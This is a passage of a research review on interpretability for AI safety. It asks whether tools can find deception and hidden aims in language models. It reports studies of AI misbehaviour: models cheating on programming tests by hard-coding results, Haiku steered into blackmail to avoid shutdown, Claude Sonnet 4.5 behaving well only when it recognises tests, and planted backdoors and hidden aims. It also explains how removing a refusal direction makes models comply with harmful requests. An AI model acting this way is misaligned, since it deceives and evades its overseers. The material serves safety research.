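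With the best model for each measure, HyVE chose the correct role label from five options for 79% of components and correctly described the overall task for 83% of circuits. Always choosing the most common role would have been correct for 44% of components. HyVE's written descriptions of components were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

The agent's initial guesses usually fit its observations, and most of the trouble came in testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 93% of the time, but its experiments more often tested only part of the hypothesis. Newer models will probably make fewer coding errors.

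Testing also raised the scores less than might be expected. Without it, Claude's accuracy fell from 79% to 73% on roles and from 75% to 65% on tasks. The researchers also tried Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It intervened on the model in only 15 of 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other 4 it inferred the answer from the examples without loading the model. It still described the task correctly as often as HyVE did, so an agent can give a correct answer without having verified it.

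This matters more when the answer is harder to guess. Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or seems to use, to add three numbers. Claude explained eight correctly and two partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best task score on the benchmark, got seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* documents problems with checking agents against published circuits. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 14 tool calls per component on six known circuits, but it matched the published explanations about as well as the same model did after reading one fixed set of results. Claude could also recite the indirect-object circuit from memory, so the researchers mixed scrambled data into its results to test whether it used the evidence. Its accuracy fell substantially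 only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. Claude seems to use the evidence, but its memory may make up for much of the missing information.

The published explanations can be wrong too. Earlier researchers described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

The same researchers propose a check that needs no human labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's output. They scored groupings of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores if heads were more interchangeable within groups than between them. Across five circuits, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The check can rule out a bad grouping, but it doesn't test whether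 the description of a group is correct.

### Explaining behaviour from the outside

Agents do better when they can test an explanation by editing the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) introduced CHIVE, a system that searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour and investigates the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. A full investigation runs 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1 to $2.

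These explanations describe what in the prompt causes a behaviour but not the computation in between, so they don't add to coverage. Karvonen and colleagues did, however, use them to test tools for examining a model's internals. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether an edit would change the model's behaviour, given either the conversation alone or the conversation plus one of three tools: latents with automatic labels, natural language autoencoders, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations.

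None of the tools improved the predictor's predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely described one as causing the other. The natural language autoencoders did so for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools, without success. They allowed only tools that read activations, because an intervention could have revealed the answer directly. The result therefore isn't evidence against circuit tracing, which relies on interventions.

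### Audits of planted behaviours

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an agent finds it. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* is an early example. It also describes an agent that writes tests for a given behaviour, and 88% of those tests measured what they were supposed to.

In *AuditBench*, a larger comparison, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version and could make ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but for some versions that criticised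 AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool provides relevant evidence but the agent doesn't reach the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. Its active latents concerned the input and output formats of programming problems, but agents asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A tool that steered the models towards honesty misled agents by making the models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agents' success rate fell to 22.3%. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and stronger agents may make better use of the same evidence.

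It is also unclear how well success on planted behaviours predicts success on natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the training method strongly affects how easily tools can read a planted behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which covers planted clinical biases, agents without access to the model's internals did better when the model was more likely to put its bias into words (correlation 0.79).

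### What the machines cost

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take 3,844 H100-hours. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope collection, from 2024, took more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute, which is at least nine times the estimate for that transcoder. Small models need much less compute. *CLT-Forge* reports about 141 H100-hours for Llama-3.2-1B, although the resulting transcoder left a quarter of the variance unexplained.

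Trying out settings and evaluating the results add to the compute required. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 hours on H200 GPUs, and other training runs, including sweeps over different settings, took roughly 525 to 650 hours. The evaluations and case studies took about 230 more hours, plus 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude as a judge.

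The table gives rough costs for the 5 million latents on Gemma 2 9B. The GPU price and the length of the labels are assumptions.

| Job | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the transcoder | 3,844 hours at $3 | about $12,000 |
| Labelling every latent | 2,000 tokens read and 50 written, at the Claude Opus prices that Karvonen and colleagues give | about $56,000 |
| Testing every label | $1 to $2 each, as for a CHIVE investigation | $5 million to $10 million |

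Testing is by far the largest cost, but a big AI developer could afford it, and Karvonen and colleagues found that cheaper models could run successful investigations for less than a tenth of the price. So neither compute nor the number of labels is the main obstacle for a model of this size. Compute could become the main obstacle for much larger models, because the compute needed to find rare features may grow slightly faster than the compute needed to train the network.

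The harder problem is knowing whether a label is right. Tan (2025) argued in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the bottleneck had already moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. Tan's system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments can be replicated, and whether its findings generalise. An agent could pass the first two checks with a well-executed experiment that doesn't test its claim.

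Agents make faster progress when they have a reliable score to improve. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Claude worked largely on its own and raised a sparse autoencoder's F1 score from 0.88 to 0.97. F1 combines the share of correct items that a method finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Calculating it requires a list of correct answers, which nobody has for the features of a large language model.

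Barez and colleagues suggest that people check a random sample of machine-written explanations, perhaps 5%. They also warn that a single labelling model can repeat the same mistake across every latent it describes. For 5 million latents, 5% is 250,000 labels, or about 21 person-years at ten minutes each. A sample of 1,000 labels is enough to estimate the error rate. One person could check them in about a month, and if 10% of all labels were wrong, the estimate would usually be within two percentage points. In that case, though, about 500,000 labels would be wrong, and the sample would include only about 100 of them.

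## Whether dangerous cognition would sit in rare or shared mechanisms

If researchers can explain only part of a network, it matters whether that part includes the mechanisms behind deception and hidden aims. Some people expect these to be mechanisms that the model uses all the time and that researchers will therefore understand early. Others expect them to be active so rarely that no dictionary has a latent for them.

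### The two arguments

The argument for shared mechanisms goes roughly as follows:

1. To deceive people or pursue a hidden aim across many situations, a model has to plan, keep track of its own situation and estimate what other people know.
2. Ordinary tasks, such as negotiating a price or continuing a novel, need the same abilities.
3. Training tends to reuse existing mechanisms instead of building separate ones for deception.
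4. Dictionaries learn the most frequently active features first.

Conclusion: most of the machinery for general deception lies in the part of the network that researchers can explain.

The argument for rare mechanisms starts from the conditions under which a model misbehaves:

1. A model can behave well in nearly every situation and badly only under conditions that seldom or never occur in the text used to train dictionaries.
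2. Whatever detects those conditions is almost never active on that text.
3. A dictionary is unlikely to have a latent for something that falls below its frequency threshold, which was about once in 12 million tokens for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

Conclusion: the mechanism that starts the bad behaviour lies in the unexplained part.

Dangerous cognition could depend on both shared and rare mechanisms in the same model. The model might plan a deception with its ordinary planning machinery, but only when a rarely active mechanism triggers it. Someone who had explained only the planning machinery would know that the model can deceive, which is already clear from the fiction it writes, but wouldn't know when it will.

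The third premise of the first argument seems the weakest. Models do arithmetic with thousands of neurons implementing many heuristics, although a single rule would be enough. "Deception" could likewise be a collection of habits tied to particular situations. A model that has learned to flatter users, for instance, doesn't need to plan anything.

The conditions in the second argument can be rare per token and still come up often. One that appears once in 10 billion tokens is far below the threshold for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, but it would occur a hundred times a day in a hypothetical service that processed a trillion tokens a day.

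### Refusal directions

Refusing a request isn't dangerous, but it matters for safety and happens in many different situations, which makes it a useful test of whether such behaviours share a mechanism. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. The difference is a direction r, and with r scaled to length 1, they could remove it from any activation x:

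x′ = x − (x · r)r

Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply after researchers removed one direction from the models' activations at every layer and token. Adding the direction instead made the models refuse harmless requests.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of requests that treat the model as a person. Each direction came from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of them to Gemma 2 9B made it refuse more than 90% of prompts, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded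 its refusals.

Removing directions gave a different picture. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that each model then answered:

| Direction removed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of refusal (range over 11) | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| From a mixture of all 11 kinds | 81% | 70% | 87% |

Mixing the kinds of refusal plausibly cancels out what is peculiar to each and leaves what they have in common. The sparse dictionaries for Gemma and Llama support this reading. A small core of latents was linked to many kinds of refusal, while a longer tail, including latents for legal disclaimers, was linked to only one or a few. However, removing the general safety direction alone, the one closest to the direction that Arditi and colleagues found, undid only 2% to 14% of refusals. This is puzzling because the paper's text describes safety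 refusals as collapsing when that direction is removed.

This is good evidence for a shared mechanism near the output, but it doesn't cover how the model detects requests it should refuse. Joad and colleagues read the latents at one position, just before the answer begins, and note that this misses earlier features that respond to the request itself. Those earlier steps may be much more varied. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled request for malware, for example, latents for refusal were easy to find, but error nodes hid whatever had activated them. Joad and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Prakash and colleagues that found refusal latents which become active only when someone suppresses earlier ones. Deception could have the same structure, with many triggers leading to a few common final steps.

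### Persona features

The best evidence for shared mechanisms comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect, and looked for the cause inside the model (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

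Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's original training. They then ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and picked out the 1,000 or so latents whose average activity had risen most. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it produced malicious answers. Subtracting the directions of the ten latents that did so most strongly reduced the bad behaviour in the fine-tuned models.

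The most effective latent, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. GPT-4o had presumably learned to imitate morally questionable characters from its training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it more likely to act like one in general. The dictionary had learned these latents from ordinary text before the fine-tuning, as the shared-mechanism argument predicts.

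The toxic-persona latent also gave early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, its activity rose substantially at 5% bad examples, while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. Malicious answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming problems, which scored 0% on the same test.

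OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked for latents that had become less active. The latent whose activity had fallen most seemed to represent the model's normal helpful persona, and strengthening it brought the misalignment score below 1%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, could produce it on demand and were comparing models before and after a short period of narrow training. When they chose latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100, and someone reading through those might have noticed them. However, they had not worked out how to find which latents caused bad behaviour without already having a test for that behaviour. The evidence also comes from behaviour that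 resembles a stock villain, a common figure in fiction. A model might not have a ready-made latent for an aim that no character in its training text ever had.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) extends the idea to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers start with a written description of a trait, collect responses that show it and responses that don't, and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. They can use the resulting direction, called a persona vector, to detect when a model's behaviour shifts towards the trait. But they have to name the trait first, so they can't use the method to search for an aim that nobody has thought of.

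### A workspace for flexible reasoning

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a more general result in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that Claude does its flexible reasoning through a small set of directions that many parts of the network can read, much as some neuroscientists think conscious thought depends on a "global workspace" in the brain.

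To find these directions, they measured how a small change in the residual stream at each layer affects the final layer, at the current token and at later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. Combining this average with the matrix that produces the logits gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at some point. Only about 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers.

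Claude uses directions that represent words even when it doesn't say those words. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the "spider" direction is active in its middle layers. When researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6.

They then tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of an activation. They obtained a vector for each concept, such as rugby, by prompting the model to talk about it and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split the vector into a workspace part, made of at most 16 of the word directions, and a remainder. In one experiment, Claude had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers replaced one part of the chosen item's vector with the same part of another item's, and counted a success if the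 new item became one of the model's five most likely outputs. In another experiment, they did the same for the unspoken middle step of 90 two-step questions, and counted a success only if the model's top answer changed to match the new step.

| | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the workspace part | 6–7% (median) | 10–15% |
| Success when exchanging the workspace part | 59% | 61% |
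| Success when exchanging the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The same, with the workspace part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that when the remainder has an effect, it's mostly because later layers use it to change the workspace.

Many other tasks don't need the workspace. After Claude read a passage in Spanish, the researchers swapped the "Spanish" and "French" directions. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Suppressing the most active workspace directions across many layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely changed scores on multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification.

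This supports the shared-mechanism argument, because a model would probably need flexible reasoning to work out a new plan for deceiving someone. The workspace accounts for at most about 10% of the variance at any layer, which is another reason not to judge coverage by variance. Sparse dictionaries do contain some latents that line up with the workspace.

However, the researchers chose the word directions for their effect on what the model says, so that effect isn't surprising. The two-step questions are better evidence, because the model never says the middle step. In the naming experiment, the researchers also scaled every change to the same size, so the 59% and 5% compare how effective the two kinds of direction are at equal strength, not how much each contributes at its natural strength. At 6.5% of the variance, the workspace part would be only about a quarter as long as the whole concept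 vector.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the findings with their own theory of the brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*. They see close similarities and also limits, and they propose further tests to address the limits. An outside author reproduces a small example on an open model in *J-Space*.

The most important limitation for safety, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, is that well-practised tasks can bypass the workspace, and a well-practised misbehaviour might do the same. For example, when Claude wraps text to a fixed width, it tracks the length of the line without any number appearing in the workspace. A model that had been rewarded thousands of times for hiding a certain kind of mistake might hide it just as automatically. The method also misses concepts that have no one-token name, and nobody can yet predict which tasks will use the workspace.

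A clear reading of a model's internal activity may still not show whether the model is doing something dangerous. In one test, the words "fake" and "fraud" were active because Claude had correctly identified some search results as a trick. The same words were active in a model trained to cheat at programming. An alarm based on such words would also go off for novels and honest reports of fraud. If it flagged 1% of ordinary conversations and one conversation in a million was dangerous, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real case.

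### Hidden triggers

In 2024 experiments cited by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally unless a particular cue appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the hidden behaviour. The experiments show that a model can combine ordinary behaviour with a rarely triggered exception, but not that such an exception would develop without someone deliberately training it in.

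Anthropic researchers later found that a simple linear classifier could tell almost perfectly when these models were about to misbehave. They trained it on generic pairs of statements, such as yes and no answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous, rather than on examples of the misbehaviour. The trigger was rare, but its effect on the models' activations lay along a direction that was easy to find. The classifier is therefore useful for monitoring a model while it runs, but it doesn't help someone inspecting the model beforehand without knowing the cue, because there is nothing to detect until the cue appears.

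The theoretical results are more discouraging. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will reveal. The classifier misbehaves only on inputs that carry a valid digital signature, and finding such an input without the secret key is practically impossible. Someone who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, but the researchers proved that for some simple kinds of network, even full access to the weights doesn't help detect the backdoor.

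These proofs rule out any general guarantee that inspection will find every backdoor. They are much weaker evidence about aims that arise by accident, because an adversary designs the backdoors to be undetectable, and ordinary training has no obvious reason to produce anything similar. The proofs that apply to inspectors with full access to the network also cover much simpler networks than a large language model.

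### Look-alike latents

Even when a dictionary has a latent for the decisive mechanism, researchers may not recognise it. In their May 2026 note, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic describe finding several latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested these in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of the latents made it resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not.

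The researchers compare that latent with a similar-looking one. Like their two latents for "green", the two differed in which later latents they affected. The one that led to blackmail fed latents for acting on desperation, while the other fed latents for only describing a willingness to act.

This example doesn't clearly support either argument, though it is sometimes counted as evidence for rare mechanisms. Desperation is a common theme in text, and the dictionary had latents for it, but several had similar descriptions and it was hard to choose the right one. This weakens the inference that a mechanism in constant use is easy to find. The evidence is also preliminary, and artificially strengthening a latent shows what it can cause, not that Haiku would ever activate it that strongly by itself.

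### Searching for planted aims

A more direct test is to plant a hidden aim in a model and see whether investigators can find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. Four teams that hadn't been told the aim looked for it, and three found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. Because the successful teams could search the training data, their success doesn't show that tools for examining the model's internals would have been enough on their own.

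Gurnee and colleagues later examined the same model with their word directions. The directions for "reward" and "bias" were active at the start of its answers even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and neither was active in a comparison model without the hidden aim. That looks like a shared mechanism, present whatever the topic. In the model trained to cheat at programming, by contrast, the directions for words such as "secretly" and "trick" were active on ordinary programming requests but not on other topics, so an investigator who never asked about programming would have missed them.

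Both results may make the task look easier than it would be in practice. The developers had trained both models on documents describing the intended behaviour, and the words that revealed that behaviour are the kind those documents would contain. In the programming model, the directions for these words were already active after training on the documents, before any training had rewarded cheating. The directions may therefore have reflected the content of the documents as well as what the model tended to do.

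In AuditBench, how much auditing tools helped depended on how the models were trained. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and then trained the models not to confess. On document-trained models with the milder form of this concealment training, tools that use the model's internals raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40% to 47%. On conversation-trained models, the rate stayed at about 34% with or without them. With the stronger form of concealment training, tools that had helped on easier models often made the agent do worse. The best tool overall, which doesn't use the internals, succeeded in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models but gave much smaller gains on conversation-trained models.

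Natural aims would probably be even harder to find. Investigators of a planted aim know that there is something to find, and can often compare the model with a version that lacks it. Planting an aim also takes only a short period of narrow training, so the aim is likely to be one of the biggest changes in the model. A natural aim might develop gradually over months of training that also changes thousands of other things, and no document would describe it. On the other hand, the models in AuditBench were trained not to confess. A model with a natural aim might have had no such training, and a few direct questions could be enough to expose the aim.

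### Evidence that would favour each side

The shared-mechanism argument would be stronger if dictionaries trained before a problem appeared repeatedly contained the latents that control it. The toxic-persona latent is one such case, but researchers deliberately created that problem with narrow training. Cases in which the problem arose unexpectedly during a developer's normal training would be better evidence. So would finding that suppressing one small set of latents prevents deception in many unrelated situations, while suppressing random sets of the same size doesn't.

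The rare-mechanism argument would gain support if researchers traced a natural misbehaviour discovered by users or testers and found that error nodes accounted for its trigger. They could then add similar text to the dictionary's training data and see whether a latent for the trigger appeared. Another sign would be a misbehaviour that fades from the workspace as training continues to reward it, without becoming less common in the model's output.

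One experiment could test both arguments. Researchers would plant the same harmless but distinctive behaviour in several copies of a model, each with a different trigger. The triggers would range from one that appears once in 100,000 tokens of the dictionary's training data to one that never appears. A separate team would then look for latents for the trigger and for the behaviour. If they found latents for the behaviour in every copy but none for triggers rarer than the dictionary's frequency threshold, both arguments would be right about different parts of the same mechanism. If the behaviour's latents were also missing below that threshold, the case for shared machinery would be much weaker.

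## How much coverage a safety claim needs

A developer that can explain only part of a model may still be able to show that the model represents something, since it needs to find that representation only once. But to show that the model never does something, the developer has to rule it out everywhere, including in mechanisms too rare for any dictionary to have learned.

### Three kinds of claim

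The claim that a feature is present needs the least coverage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) how the company's researchers found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This finding would hold even if the dictionary had missed most of the model's other features. Presence claims do need an intervention like this one, since a latent can match a concept by chance.

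A claim about how a model produced a particular output needs a faithful trace of that computation. In the Dallas example, replacing Texas with California was enough to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku used a "Texas" step, without explaining the rest of the model. But a claim that the model reached "Austin" *only* through Texas would have been wrong, because the graph also contained a shortcut. Such a claim rules out every other route, so even for a single prompt, it requires an account of the error nodes and the attention patterns.

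The most demanding claim is that nothing in the model does X, for example that nothing in it would insert security flaws into its developer's code. Suppose the probability that such a mechanism exists is p, and that a search would find it with probability d if it did exist. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

With p at 10%, this gives:

| Chance that the search would find the mechanism | Probability that it exists after an empty search |
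|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The chance of finding a particular mechanism can be much lower than the share of a model's behavior that has been explained. Researchers might explain 99% of what a model does on ordinary text and still have only a 25% chance of finding a mechanism that is almost never active on such text. Repeating the search doesn't help if it misses the same things every time.

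Some weaker claims need no interpretability. If a model never does X in 3 million test conversations, we can be about 95% confident that it does X less than once in a million conversations of that kind. This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently because it recognises them. Interpretability is most useful where those assumptions are doubtful.

### Full understanding as the goal

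Olah has long worked towards understanding all the parts of a network. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-wrote, explains that if researchers could list every feature, they could begin to show that certain kinds of circuit don't exist. This strategy is called enumerative safety. In a 2023 debate, *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, Charbel objected that the procedure was "very poorly specified", though he later said the first results from sparse dictionaries had changed his mind a little.

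Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from late 2025. He argues partly that different explanations can fit the same observed behaviour, especially if the model might be scheming. He compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, when a debugger would quickly expose several wrong assumptions. He also argues that if people know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

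Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. For example, they can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations and see whether the model still works. Every technique scores zero on the strictest existing tests, so researchers use weaker tests for now. As evidence of progress, Gao cites the circuits in weight-sparse models, which are far smaller than GPT-2's 26-head circuit for indirect objects and which a person can often understand in a day each. He hopes for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2.

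A commenter on the essay gives what seems the best reply. No person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Looking up only the detail relevant to one question isn't enough, because a perfect answer also requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. Gao's side could settle for good but imperfect arguments, but the commenter doubts these too, since models contain backup components that take over when others fail. And if imperfect arguments are enough, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the practical one.

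This is a strong objection to using full understanding to prove that something is absent. It is weaker against Gao's point about future models, because even an incomplete account of why a method works could show when it is likely to fail.

### Partial understanding for practical use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering partly because of its own results with sparse dictionaries. It published those results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*.

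The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts missing from the training examples. The team compared classifiers that used a dictionary's latents with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. The probes were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. The latents did worse, although the team had expected them to generalise better because they were supposed to correspond to meaningful concepts. Training dictionaries on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

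Probes trained on the dictionary's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. So the reconstruction error contained information about harmful intent, which is direct evidence that dictionaries can leave out information that matters for safety.

The team then reduced its work on dictionaries. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction without knowing how small the error had to be for a dictionary to be useful. The team sees no sign that the approximation error is going away, or that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough to replace frontier models. It now recommends choosing a task with a measurable result, such as finding a hidden goal that someone else has planted in a model, and trying the simplest methods first. It still considers dictionaries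 useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do because someone has to supply labelled examples of the concept.

The main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model was better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's activations for this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) also concludes, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

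The 8% may not be the model's true rate, since steering can have side effects. But the example shows that a small amount of understanding can cast serious doubt on a safety claim, even when it is far too little to establish one.

In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda was hopeful about methods that would pick up 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time, provided that other safeguards filled the gaps. Such a method would make a very good monitor, because it would almost certainly detect a covered concept that the model used in ten separate conversations. But if the other 10% were always the same concepts, it would never detect them, however long it ran.

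The best objection to the practical approach, made by another commenter on Gao's essay, is that developers who keep changing a model until a warning signal disappears may remove the signal and leave the problem. DeepMind's team acknowledges a similar risk, giving the example of a lie detector that does well on a benchmark by recognising only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". The commenter thinks deeper understanding would be harder to fool and would help developers correct the cause. That seems plausible, but nobody has yet shown it on a large model.

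### The case against reverse engineering

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistake, because complex systems such as brains and the weather don't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They see no reason to expect a large neural network to do so. On their view, the lack of useful results after years of work is what we should expect. They would rather study models from the top down, starting with behaviour and with patterns of activity spread across the network.

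Their argument has some force because large models contain so much data. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, as much as 400,000 novels of half a megabyte each. An explanation short enough for a person to read would have to leave out nearly all of that data.

The number of weights in a network doesn't determine how long an explanation of it must be. A few cosine terms describe how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113, although its weights look like noise. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues more generally that biologists have made great progress with complex systems, and that interpretability researchers have the advantage that they can record every activation and repeat an experiment as often as they like. The company estimates that fewer than 150 people work on interpretability full time, so slow progress so far may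 be weak evidence about what is possible.

The comparison with biology works well for claims that a mechanism is present and for claims about particular outputs, but it is less reassuring for claims that a mechanism is absent. Doctors can understand how a drug lowers blood pressure without knowing whether it has a rare, unrelated effect, which is partly why regulators require trials. Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore probably right that no short account will show that a large model is safe, but they go too far if they conclude that partial accounts are of little use.

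### Bounding the part that nobody has explained

Researchers could also try to show that the unexplained part can't change the result, without finding out what it contains. Suppose the logit for refusing a request is 5 higher than the logit for complying, and that the error nodes together can't shift this difference by more than 2. The refusal logit will then be at least 3 higher, whatever the error nodes represent.

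A useful limit on how much a disturbance can grow is hard to prove for a deep network. If each of 20 layers can at most triple a disturbance, the guaranteed limit after the last layer is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times the original size. Real disturbances grow far less, but a proof of a tighter limit has to show why.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues, tested this approach on small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The researchers wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies that guaranteed a minimum accuracy. A better understanding of the model allowed shorter proofs and tighter guarantees. The main obstacle, even in models the researchers understood well, was small errors with no apparent structure, which added up until the guarantee became weak.

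The Alignment Research Center has proposed replacing strict proofs with formal heuristic arguments. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu suggest assuming that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, then revising the estimate. Suppose 100 unexplained effects each add or subtract 0.1 from the difference between the two logits. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and shift the difference by 10, which would overturn the lead of 5. If their signs are independent, the typical shift is 0.1 × √100, or 1, and a shift of 5 is extremely unlikely.

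The danger is that a hidden mechanism might make the effects correlate. A good heuristic argument would have to include that connection, so a person or a program still has to find it. The Center hopes that software could find it without producing anything a person could read, which would avoid the limits of human understanding.

So far this works only on a very small scale. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often small language models give outputs too rare for random sampling to catch. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity worked better than random sampling, but worse than searching for inputs that cause those outputs. That search would fail if nobody could find the trigger. In January 2026 *AlgZoo* presented networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that were still uninterpreted, so the theory is still far from handling a frontier model.

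A less ambitious method, mechanistic anomaly detection, flags inputs that the model processes in an unusual way. Researchers record the model's internal activity on a set of trusted inputs, then measure how far its activity on each new input departs from that record. They don't need to know what a departure means, so the method might detect a rare trigger even if no dictionary has a latent for it.

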